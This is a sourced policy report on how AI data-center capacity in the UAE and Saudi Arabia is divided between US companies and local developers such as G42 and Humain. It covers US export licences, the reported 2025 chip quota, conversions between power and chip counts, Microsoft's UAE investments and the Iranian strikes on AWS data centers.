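# How Gulf AI data-center capacity is divided between US companies and local developers, and whether the local share can train frontier models

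## Who builds, owns, operates and uses a Gulf AI campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) on a scale that few other countries have attempted. An AI data center is a building, or a campus of several buildings, that holds thousands of specialized chips and their power supply and cooling. Companies use the chips to train AI models and run them for customers. The industry measures the size of a data center by its electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest known is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which draws 1,246 MW.

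Gulf plans are much larger than that. Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, is planning a 5 GW campus. According to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026), Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, wants 1.9 GW across the kingdom by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Saudi Arabia's data centers had a combined capacity of only 467 MW in early 2026.

Both states want to rent computing power to foreign companies, mostly American ones, and want their own institutions to build AI models. The chips are American and need US government permission to enter either country. The headline size of a campus is therefore a poor guide to what a local developer (a Gulf company, institute or university that trains its own models) can do with it. The developer depends on the local share, which is the capacity left for Gulf entities' own purposes after the promises to US companies. The harder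 question is whether that share could train a frontier model, one about as capable as the strongest in existence.

### The layers of a campus

An AI campus consists of land, a power supply (a substation, a grid connection and perhaps gas turbines), a building with cooling, and the chips inside it. The operator is the company that runs the chips and controls who gets access to them, and the tenant is the company that has contracted to use the computing. One company can own all of these parts and be both operator and tenant, or each part and role can belong to a different company.

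A single campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how many companies can share these roles. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and electrical infrastructure, according to the directory Data Center Observer. Crusoe, a data-center developer, constructed the buildings. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, among the partners. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI adds that Oracle does not operate the facility itself, so some other company manages the power and cooling while Oracle supplies the computing. The 824 MW site has an estimated capital cost of $31.2 billion.

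Lancium, Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI could each accurately list Abilene among their projects. The tenant has the most control over who can train a model there, because it decides what the chips work on. The operator comes next, since it can cut a tenant off. The owner of the chips has a say later, when a contract runs out and it picks the next user. Owning the land or the building brings rent and some bargaining power, but no computing power.

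Outsiders often cannot tell who holds which layer. Epoch AI estimates capacity partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, but it acknowledges in its methodology that the chip owner and the user may still be unclear. Company announcements do not always help. In Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025), Amazon's cloud division and Humain announced plans to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips in one facility, but that wording does not show who would own the chips or control access to them.

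The division matters for AI safety because whoever trains a model determines which company's policy and, to a large extent, which country's law govern the training. If OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI's safety policy determines which dangerous capabilities its staff test for and what would make them stop. OpenAI must also follow US law, including California's SB 53, a 2025 statute that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. If G42, the UAE's leading AI company, trains a model on identical chips in the next hall, G42's policy applies instead, along with UAE law and any conditions that Washington attached to the chips. UAE law also covers OpenAI's training there, but the UAE has so far held off on binding rules for AI.

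### The companies and the people who control them

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group founded in 2018. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, backs the company, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds and leases out data centers, including most of those that Microsoft uses for AI in the UAE. Another unit, Core42, sells cloud computing. In 2021, G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna and the state telecoms company e& owned 40 percent, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. MGX has since invested in Khazna too.

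MGX is an investment firm that Mubadala and G42 launched in 2024 (Soliman 2026, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*). Sheikh Tahnoun also heads it. By mid-2026 it had raised $49 billion through an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. MGX was one of the four initial equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program in the United States. Such a stake earns a financial return but does not in itself provide computing time.

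Two Emirati institutions outside G42 also train models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is an Abu Dhabi government research institute known for its Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi that opened in 2019.

Saudi Arabia has concentrated more of these roles in one company, Humain, which builds data centers, buys chips, sells cloud services and develops an Arabic language model, ALLaM. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion, which he chairs. Sources differ on the exact shareholding. In October 2026, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) still described PIF as the owner, while Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the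 Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) says the state oil company Aramco holds 49 percent. The state controls Humain under either account.

That could loosen. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and Hancock relays a Bloomberg report that G42 has held preliminary talks with US companies about selling them a majority stake. If that sale went through, US companies would own most of G42, and it would be harder to describe as local.

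Among the US companies, Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services (AWS) are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers and rent out the computing. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develop models and need somewhere to train and run them. Epoch AI now lists xAI's sites under the name SpaceXAI. In *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, Humain announced xAI as its partner for a Saudi site of at least 500 MW.

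### Why the chips need permission from Washington

US export controls cover Nvidia's advanced chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. If a seller needs an export licence, BIS must approve the shipment to a named recipient abroad.

On paper, exporting the most advanced chips to any country requires a licence. In practice, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS applies the requirement only to countries on three of its lists and to companies, wherever they operate, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Gulf became subject to the requirement through one of those lists, D:4, which Washington drew up over missile technology and which included both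 the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

The rules have also changed considerably. According to May guidance from BIS (2026), they began covering foreign branches of Chinese and similar companies in November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation, folded that coverage into the worldwide requirement, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the regulation.

China is the main reason for the caution. CSIS points out that people can use AI chips remotely, so the wrong user can get computing power without any chip leaving the data center. Storing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad also adds another place where they could be stolen. G42, which had Chinese ties, told the CSIS researchers that it had sold its Chinese investments and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment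 being removed. CSIS was only partly persuaded, because Bloomberg had reported that the investments went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm under Sheikh Tahnoun. G42 and Microsoft said security at the site matched normal US commercial standards, and the researchers found nothing on their visit to contradict this. CSIS questions whether those standards are enough against a determined state, and raises the same question about American data centers.

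In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favored country group, A:5, but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips there, with exceptions for the UAE government and for companies that BIS has approved. An exception applies only if the final recipient and all the end users are approved, so an approved owner cannot receive chips without a licence and let an unapproved tenant use them. Saudi Arabia is not in A:5, so Humain depends on licences.

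### Announced, permitted, delivered, running

Humain's dealings with Nvidia show that a plan, a permit, a shipment and a working machine can be very different things, though news reports often treat them as the same.

In May 2025 Nvidia described plans for Humain sites of up to 500 MW, to be built over five years, with 18,000 GB300 chips (from its Blackwell Ultra generation) in the first phase. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) later reported construction in Riyadh and Dammam, with as much as 100 MW due in the second quarter of 2026. At that point Humain had Saudi approval to buy the 18,000 chips but not yet American approval. By November the plan had grown to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, now divided between Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*.

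That came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. The authorization only sets a limit on purchases, and the chips still have to be bought and delivered. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, urged the US government to set a timeline for delivering chips after approval, because advanced chips quickly become outdated.

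By September 2026, Humain's Nvidia-based cloud in Saudi Arabia provided 1.1 MW, according to *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026). At the power per chip that Humain plans for the same type of server, 1.1 MW is enough for fewer than 500 chips. That is far fewer than 600,000, although it doesn't count anything else Humain runs.

Delivered hardware also takes time to start operating, even where permission is not an obstacle. At Abilene, Oracle began bringing in racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building became fully operational in late September. Two later buildings looked finished from above in March 2026 and began operating about two months later.

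The layers can also be at different stages. Nexithon Technologies describes two loans that Humain signed in November 2026 with the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund. One pays for chips to fill about 25 MW, and the other pays for substations and transmission lines that could serve 1 GW. Someone who reads only about the second loan will mistake the 1 GW power connection it would fund for a 1 GW campus.

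### From megawatts to chips

Some agreements give a number of chips and others an amount of power, so comparing them requires a conversion. The Middle East Institute's memo uses roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Humain's October 2026 expansion plan has about 27,000 chips in 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kW per chip, which is about 50% more.

Most of the gap disappears when the Humain figure is separated into its two phases. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), relaying The National, describes a small phase with B300 chips, from the same generation as the GB300, and a larger one for 2027 with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. One building at Abilene and a Japanese national facility that NVIDIA (2026) announced in July help check this.

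| Project or estimate | Chips | Power | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ratio, Middle East Institute | about 500,000 | 1,000 MW | 2.0 kW |
| One Abilene building, Epoch AI | 50,000 GB200 | 103 MW | 2.1 kW |
| Humain, first phase, EconoTimes | 6,000 B300 | 14 MW | 2.3 kW |
| Humain, 2027 phase, EconoTimes | 21,000 Vera Rubin | 70 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Humain, both phases | 27,000 | 84 MW | 3.1 kW |
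| Japanese facility, NVIDIA | 27,500 Rubin | 140 MW | 5.1 kW |

Blackwell chips (the GB200, GB300 and B300) all work out to slightly more than 2 kW each. Rubin chips draw more and make up most of Humain's order, which raises its average. The Japanese figure is about 50% higher than the one for Humain's second phase, even though both are for the same generation of chips. The most likely explanation is that the two megawatt figures include different things. NVIDIA gives "data center capacity" for Japan, which probably includes cooling and other overhead, whereas Humain may be counting little beyond the computing equipment.

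The Commerce Department stated the 2025 approvals in GB300s, so the right figure for them is 2 kW per chip, and 35,000 chips need about 70 MW. At that rate, a gigawatt would power 500,000 chips, which is the Middle East Institute's figure. A gigawatt filled from 2027 onwards with Humain's mix would power nearer 320,000, and at the Japanese ratio fewer than 200,000. The smaller number of chips is not a loss of computing, because each newer chip does more work. Epoch AI already rates a GB200 at about two and a half times an H100, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023. But as the hardware changes, the same chip quota will fill a different share of a campus planned in gigawatts, so a count of chips means little unless the model is named.

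## The draft 2025 quota: one chip in five for G42

The only reported numerical rule for dividing the UAE's chips comes from a draft US–UAE agreement of May 2025. The draft would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 20%, or 100,000, and the other 400,000 would go to US companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that wanted to build data centers in the country. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, the arrangement would run from 2025 until at least 2027 and perhaps until 2030. Two days earlier, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025), a Bloomberg report, had given the same annual total and one-fifth share.

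Both reports rely on anonymous sources (two of them, in Reuters' case). In both, the sources warned that negotiations were continuing and the terms could change, and one of Reuters' sources added that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. The negotiators had left it to a future working group to decide which chips counted as advanced and to set the security requirements. The figures are more credible because two news agencies reported them, though the same people may have briefed both.

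### What the two governments published

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus alongside a new framework between their governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a campus, with a first phase of 1 GW, that G42 would build and several US companies would help operate, but it gives no number of chips. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) also gives no chip numbers, but it promises a joint working group within 30 days. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that the administration had not yet decided some of the crucial details, let alone disclosed them.

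The Commerce Department described the campus's computing as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers. Read literally, these statements promise G42 nothing, whereas the unpublished draft would have guaranteed it a fifth of the chips. The two accounts can both be right, because G42's cloud unit, Core42, could become an approved provider, and the quota covered imports to the whole country, while the Commerce wording covers one campus.

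Writers differ widely on how certain the quota is. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), published the day after the unveiling, called it a "guaranteed import quota". Five months later, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still described the agreement as preliminary and its duration and final quantity as uncertain. Chavez's more cautious description fits the evidence better.

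### What the quota would amount to

Multiplying the annual quota by the previous section's ratios, 2 kW per chip for Blackwell hardware and 3.1 kW per chip for Humain's mostly Rubin order, gives the following power figures.

| Recipient | Chips a year | Power at 2.0 kW per chip | Power at 3.1 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 | 200 MW | 310 MW |
| US companies | 400,000 | 800 MW | 1,240 MW |
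| Total | 500,000 | 1,000 MW | 1,550 MW |

One of Reuters' sources said the numbers referred to the most advanced chips, which could mean Blackwell or Rubin, so the real figure would probably have started near the lower column and risen. *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025) used the lower ratio and put the full 5 GW campus at up to 2.5 million Nvidia chips. That equals five years of the quota, and G42's fifth would be 1 GW.

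If the agreement had ended in 2027, G42 could have bought 300,000 chips over three years, enough for 600 to 930 MW of data-center capacity. An agreement lasting through 2030 would have doubled that.

Bloomberg's sources also expected G42's share to reach the computing power of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. At two and a half H100s per Blackwell chip, 300,000 Blackwells would equal only 750,000. To reach Bloomberg's range by 2027 with 300,000 chips, the average chip would have to match between 3.3 and 5 H100s, which implies a lot of Rubin chips. G42 could also reach it with Blackwells alone in four to six years. It is unclear from Bloomberg's report which of these its sources had in mind. Either way, a quota that counts only "the most advanced" chips allows more computing power with each new generation, without being renegotiated.

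The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have been much tighter than the draft quota. A foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025). Bloomberg's sources said G42's share under the draft was about four times its limit under that rule.

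The Carnegie commentary also described tens of thousands of chips over two or three years as a manageable risk, but said more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put a Gulf company on track to build frontier-scale data centers. G42's fifth of the quota, if filled with Blackwells, would come to 500,000 H100-equivalents over two years, which is above that threshold even without the US companies' share.

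They also thought that a company with a million H100-equivalents by 2027 could build the largest training cluster in the world. Training clusters have since grown past that size. A million H100-equivalents in Blackwell chips would draw about 800 MW, roughly two-thirds of what Colossus 2 draws now.

### The price: matching data centers in the United States

The chips came with an obligation to invest in the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) says the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". Reuters' sources had described a narrower version, in which G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. The published commitment applies to the UAE instead of G42, and the UAE can meet it by paying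 for someone else's data center.

Read literally, the clause would be expensive, because it does not exempt data centers in the UAE that US companies use. Under the reported split, each megawatt for G42 would come with four for US companies, and Emirati investors would then have to fund five more in the United States. G42 had made a start there, as Patel and colleagues counted a 10 MW Core42 site in Texas and a 70 MW campus in New York State, compared with a first phase of 1 GW in Abu Dhabi.

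The words "invest in" leave open what counts as a match. They could cover a minority stake in a project that would have gone ahead anyway, such as MGX's stake in OpenAI's US Stargate program, and the White House gave no deadline. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that headline pledges of Gulf investment often include projects already under way. Senate Democrats (2025) called the promises "illusory" in a letter to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. A commitment in megawatts is easier to check than one in dollars, provided somebody publishes the list of projects.

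Lutnick seems to have taken the obligation seriously. In October 2025 Tom's Hardware, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that he would not approve Nvidia's licences until the UAE had finalized its investments. The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several administration officials. Middle East Eye, relaying another Journal report from 2025, described other obstacles. Some officials worried about Chinese access and were unsure whether to sell directly to a company under Sheikh Tahnoun at all.

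American customers, including Oracle, received the first licences under the May agreement by early October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42's approval followed in November and covered about a third of what the draft would have given it for a single year. The first Nvidia delivery was confirmed in May 2026, a year after the framework, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the joint working group had held its first interagency meeting two months earlier.

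### Whether American operators answer the critics

Many critics of the deal were worried about G42, which would get 20% of the chips. Warner, Coons and five other Democrats in Congress (Warner, Coons and colleagues, 2025) pointed to the company's history with China, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails". But a good part of the criticism was about American companies moving their own computing abroad, which applies to the other 80%.

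Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) made this argument in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, a week before the framework appeared. Even if Washington sold chips only to US companies, they wrote, each AI developer would feel pressure to use cheap Gulf energy and capital because its rivals were doing so, and an industry that the administration had promised to build at home would move overseas. They preferred a deal that would let US companies build some data centers with partners like G42, keep those companies' largest operations out of the region, and give Emirati companies enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

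Senator Warner and colleagues warned that the United States could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it depends on Taiwan for advanced semiconductors. The Senate Democrats' letter added that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out until the end of 2025, so Gulf orders would push American start-ups further back in the queue. A Democrat and a Republican also jointly asked for the return of the Diffusion Rule's protections against offshoring, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). That rule would have barred a trusted US company from putting more than 7% of its computing in any one country in a group that included the Gulf states. Neither report of the May draft mentions a similar cap.

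The administration mostly argued that the chips could be controlled. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told an audience that people imagine AI chips as diamonds that a smuggler could carry in a briefcase, when they are more like mainframe computers, which inspectors can easily track (The National, 2025). Patel and colleagues agreed that someone has to count the chips in person, since anyone with physical access to a chip can fake its reported location. They thought diversion was unlikely because US hyperscalers, or firms close to them, would run most of the computing.

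Counting racks is a good check against smuggling, but it doesn't show who is renting the chips or what they are training. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that customer checks can fail, citing Huawei, which obtained most of the silicon for its own AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary. A US operator can run better checks than an unknown one, and Washington can punish it for failing to do so. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that US cloud companies also have a limited view of what their customers do.

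Other defenders cited competition with China. In *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (2025), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute wrote that if Washington turned the Gulf away, China would quickly take its place. The argument was weak for the chips of 2025. Warner and colleagues replied that China made fewer AI chips in total than the deals offered, and Patel and colleagues, who supported the deals, also thought Huawei had no capacity to spare for export. The argument is stronger for later years. Chavez, who saw real benefits in the partnerships, thought the time to establish them might be running out as Chinese chips improved.

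There was also disagreement about whether power or chips were the bottleneck. In its January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute argued that the United States needs as much total computing as possible to stay ahead of China, and should therefore build overseas as well as at home. Patel and colleagues thought American grids were reaching their limits. If power is the bottleneck, a US company may benefit from putting a chip in Abu Dhabi because it could start work sooner there than in Texas, but if chips are scarce, sending one abroad leaves one fewer to use in Texas. The critics thought easier permits would solve most of the power problem, and suggested building in Canada, Australia, Finland and Norway to cover the rest.

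Reserving 80% of the chips for American tenants would address much of the concern about control, because those tenants would decide what the chips train. It would also reduce some of the worry about Chinese access, although the conditions on the other 20% matter more for that. Chavez expected the licences for that 20% to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to give US officials inspection rights.

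The split does not address the risks of location. If the concern is that important American computing would be within reach of a Gulf government and its enemies, the 400,000 chips a year sent there under American management are a larger exposure than G42's 100,000. The host state would still control the land and the power supply. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conceded that a government could not easily nationalize separate data centers and pool their chips, but switching off the electricity would be much easier.

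The 2026 war in the Gulf provided some evidence for the location argument. According to Foreign Policy, Iranian drones repeatedly hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran threatened the regional infrastructure of 17 US companies and only one other named company, G42. American management did not protect Amazon's data centers and may have been why Iran attacked them.

The impact of such a loss would depend on how much computing is in the region. CSIS's *If Compute Is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* points out that computing, unlike oil, has no single point that one supplier can capture. Even at the higher ratio, one year of the US companies' quota would draw only about as much power as Colossus 2. Losing that much computing would be a disaster for its owners and a setback for the industry. Six years of the quota could draw more than 7 GW, and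 at that size the comparison with oil looks less far-fetched.

### What became of the split

No later official text appears to confirm or withdraw the 80/20 split. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, caps G42 at 35,000 chips, a fixed number rather than a share of a national total. The July 2026 rule applies to named recipients, including G42 and Core42, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

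In its July 2026 announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the May 2025 framework and recorded that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments. The chip quota that the UAE was supposed to receive in return is still known only from anonymous sources. Yet in the same month Middle East AI News wrote that the framework had "previously allowed" 500,000 chips a year with a fifth for G42, as if the draft had once been in force.

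On November 23, 2026, the US government announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, including up to 200,000 for data centers that US companies own, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). If US companies take their full allowance, a third of the chips would be left for everyone else, compared with the fifth that the 2025 draft set aside for G42. However, the Qatari figure is a total, while G42's quota would have been annual.

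## Capacity that Microsoft and other US cloud companies run in the UAE

American companies had AI chips in the UAE well before a quota was drafted, and they again came first when the Commerce Department began issuing licences under the May agreement in autumn 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, American companies with data centers in the country would operate all the chips in that first batch, and none would go to G42.

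TechInformed valued the batch at several billion dollars and Tom's Hardware at tens of billions, although both were relaying Bloomberg. The lower figure is much more plausible. CSIS estimated in early 2025 that the chips for one gigawatt cost $20 billion to $24 billion, or $40,000 to $48,000 each at 2 kW per chip. At those prices, even $20 billion would have bought more than 400,000 chips, US companies' full annual share under the draft quota. Those chips would have needed over 800 MW, while all the data centers in the UAE totaled 429 MW in 2024. The 500,000 chips in the Tom's Hardware headline are the draft's annual quota, and the licences covered far fewer.

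### Microsoft's chips, counted in A100s

Microsoft said on November 3, 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. It also said that the Trump administration had licensed it in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, this time as GB300s.

The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2020 and is two generations older than Blackwell. An "A100-equivalent" is the computing power of one A100, so one newer chip counts as several. Microsoft does not explain its conversion, but a common method compares how many 16-bit operations (standard in AI training) each chip can perform per second. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion and the H100 at 989 trillion, which makes an H100 worth about 3.2 A100s. If a GB300 is worth about two and a half H100s, as Epoch AI estimates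 for the similar GB200, it equals about eight A100s.

| Licences | A100-equivalents | H100-equivalents | Possible number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | 21,500 | about 6,800 | 6,800 to 21,500, depending on the mix |
| September 2025 | 60,400 | about 19,000 | about 7,600 GB300s |
| Total | 81,900 | about 26,000 | |

*Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, missed this distinction and reported that Microsoft could ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips". The real number is probably about an eighth of that. It could be even lower, because Microsoft may have used a measure that gives more weight to the GB300's fast low-precision arithmetic.

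About 7,600 GB300s would draw only 15 MW. They are 2% of what the draft quota would have given US companies in one year, and less than a quarter of the 35,000 that the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy two months later. At CSIS's prices, they would cost around $340 million. If the autumn licences were worth several billion dollars, most of the chips must have been for other US operators, such as Oracle. Microsoft's September approval may not have been part of the batch that Bloomberg reported in October.

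The day before the announcement, CBS broadcast an interview in which President Trump said the most advanced chips would be for the United States alone. The remark did not cancel the licences Microsoft already had, but it is unlikely to have reassured anyone planning a data center that depends on the next round of licences.

### The buildings and the money

When CSIS researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, G42 and its data-center subsidiary Khazna were working on three sites for Microsoft, two of 30 MW and one of 100 MW in the emirate of Ajman. CSIS estimated that the sites could hold nearly 100,000 H100s. The chips that Microsoft disclosed a year later are equivalent to about 26,000 H100s and would draw about 30 MW if the older ones are mostly H100s. Microsoft was therefore on track to have space for several times as many AI chips as it had announced permission to import.

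In a joint press release carried by Zawya in November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 MW of data-center capacity through Khazna, due to start coming online before the end of 2026. They did not make clear whether this includes the Ajman site, so the planned total could be about 260 MW or about 360 MW. Filling 200 MW with Blackwell chips would take 100,000 chips, about 13 times the number Microsoft was licensed for in September 2025. Some of the capacity will presumably go to ordinary cloud servers, which need no such licence, but Microsoft would still need many more AI chips to use all of it.

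The spending plan runs from 2023 to 2029 and totals $15.2 billion.

| Microsoft's spending in the UAE | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | $1.5 billion | none planned |
| AI and cloud data centers | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Total | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion |

AI chips can account for only a small part of the $4.6 billion in the first period. Even if Microsoft had bought every licensed chip by the end of 2025, they would probably have cost under $1 billion at CSIS's prices. The rest of the money must have gone to things like buildings, networking and general cloud equipment. The $5.5 billion for the second period better matches the new capacity, because chips for 200 MW would cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

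Microsoft has since announced a larger regional plan. In September 2026, seven months after the Iran war began, its president Brad Smith told Reuters that the company would spend more than $10 billion across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. According to Geo News' report of the interview, *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026), Smith said Microsoft was keeping all its pre-war plans and adding to them, but he declined to break the total down by country, partly for security reasons. TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) reports that the total covers operating costs as well as construction and equipment.

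It is hard to tell how much of this money is new, because Microsoft had already promised the UAE $7.9 billion for 2026 to 2029, and the remainder could make up more than half of the regional figure. In the Semafor report *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, Kelsey Warner (2026) called the plan a vote of confidence in the region, though a tiny one compared with global spending on AI. Microsoft also plans to invest more than $400 million in undersea and overland cables across the Middle East.

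### What Microsoft and G42 promised each other

Microsoft bought its $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 in April 2024 and received a board seat, which Smith now holds. G42 executives told CSIS that they had wanted a partnership and had not initially been looking for capital. In return for the investment, G42 agreed to run its own AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft operates the chips, and G42 is its landlord (through Khazna), its customer, and its partner in selling cloud services to the Emirati government.

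The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement alongside the investment. Despite the name, it is a contract between the companies, which they wrote in consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. It also covers "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud provider establishes who is renting its computers and why.

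According to CSIS, which draws partly on a September 2024 Semafor report, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or with militaries. CSIS also reports that contractors for the US Defense Department test the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses that China could exploit. G42 documents that the company showed to the CSIS researchers describe inspections, a duty to notify BIS of any violation of the licence terms, and closer checks on customers who train frontier models.

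Microsoft has mixed incentives as an enforcer. It owns part of G42, rents buildings from a G42 subsidiary and wants G42's help in winning customers across Africa and Asia, so reporting a violation would hurt its own business. But it also needs US licences for every later shipment, and a scandal in Abu Dhabi could cost it far more than the $1.5 billion it invested in G42. This second incentive is probably stronger as long as Microsoft needs the licences. Microsoft has only one seat on G42's board, which gives it insight into the company but not control.

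A G42 executive told CSIS that complying with the rules had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to less restricted competitors. The executive wanted the US government to standardize the requirements and apply them to companies everywhere.

### Amazon, Oracle and Google

AWS opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and one in the UAE in 2022. A cloud region is a group of data centers that serves one area. AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate power and networks, so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others working. The UAE region has three availability zones.

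In October 2024, AWS and the Emirati state telecoms company e& announced a $1 billion cloud agreement. According to CSIS, e& had signed a memorandum with Huawei earlier that year on making its networks, including its data centers, more energy-efficient. CSIS could not tell whether that work would reach any US-operated site. G42's break with Chinese suppliers did not apply to e&, so working with an Emirati partner other than G42 is not automatically safer.

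AWS did not design its regions with war in mind. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that drones caused structural damage and cut the power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the US military.

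Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not restore data stored only in one of the three UAE zones. It also gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage there spread across several zones and exceeded what even AWS's multi-zone services could withstand. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that some sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September. AWS is trying to recover what it can from the other affected zones and is replacing the lost equipment. In September it promised an update on restoring service "in the coming months".

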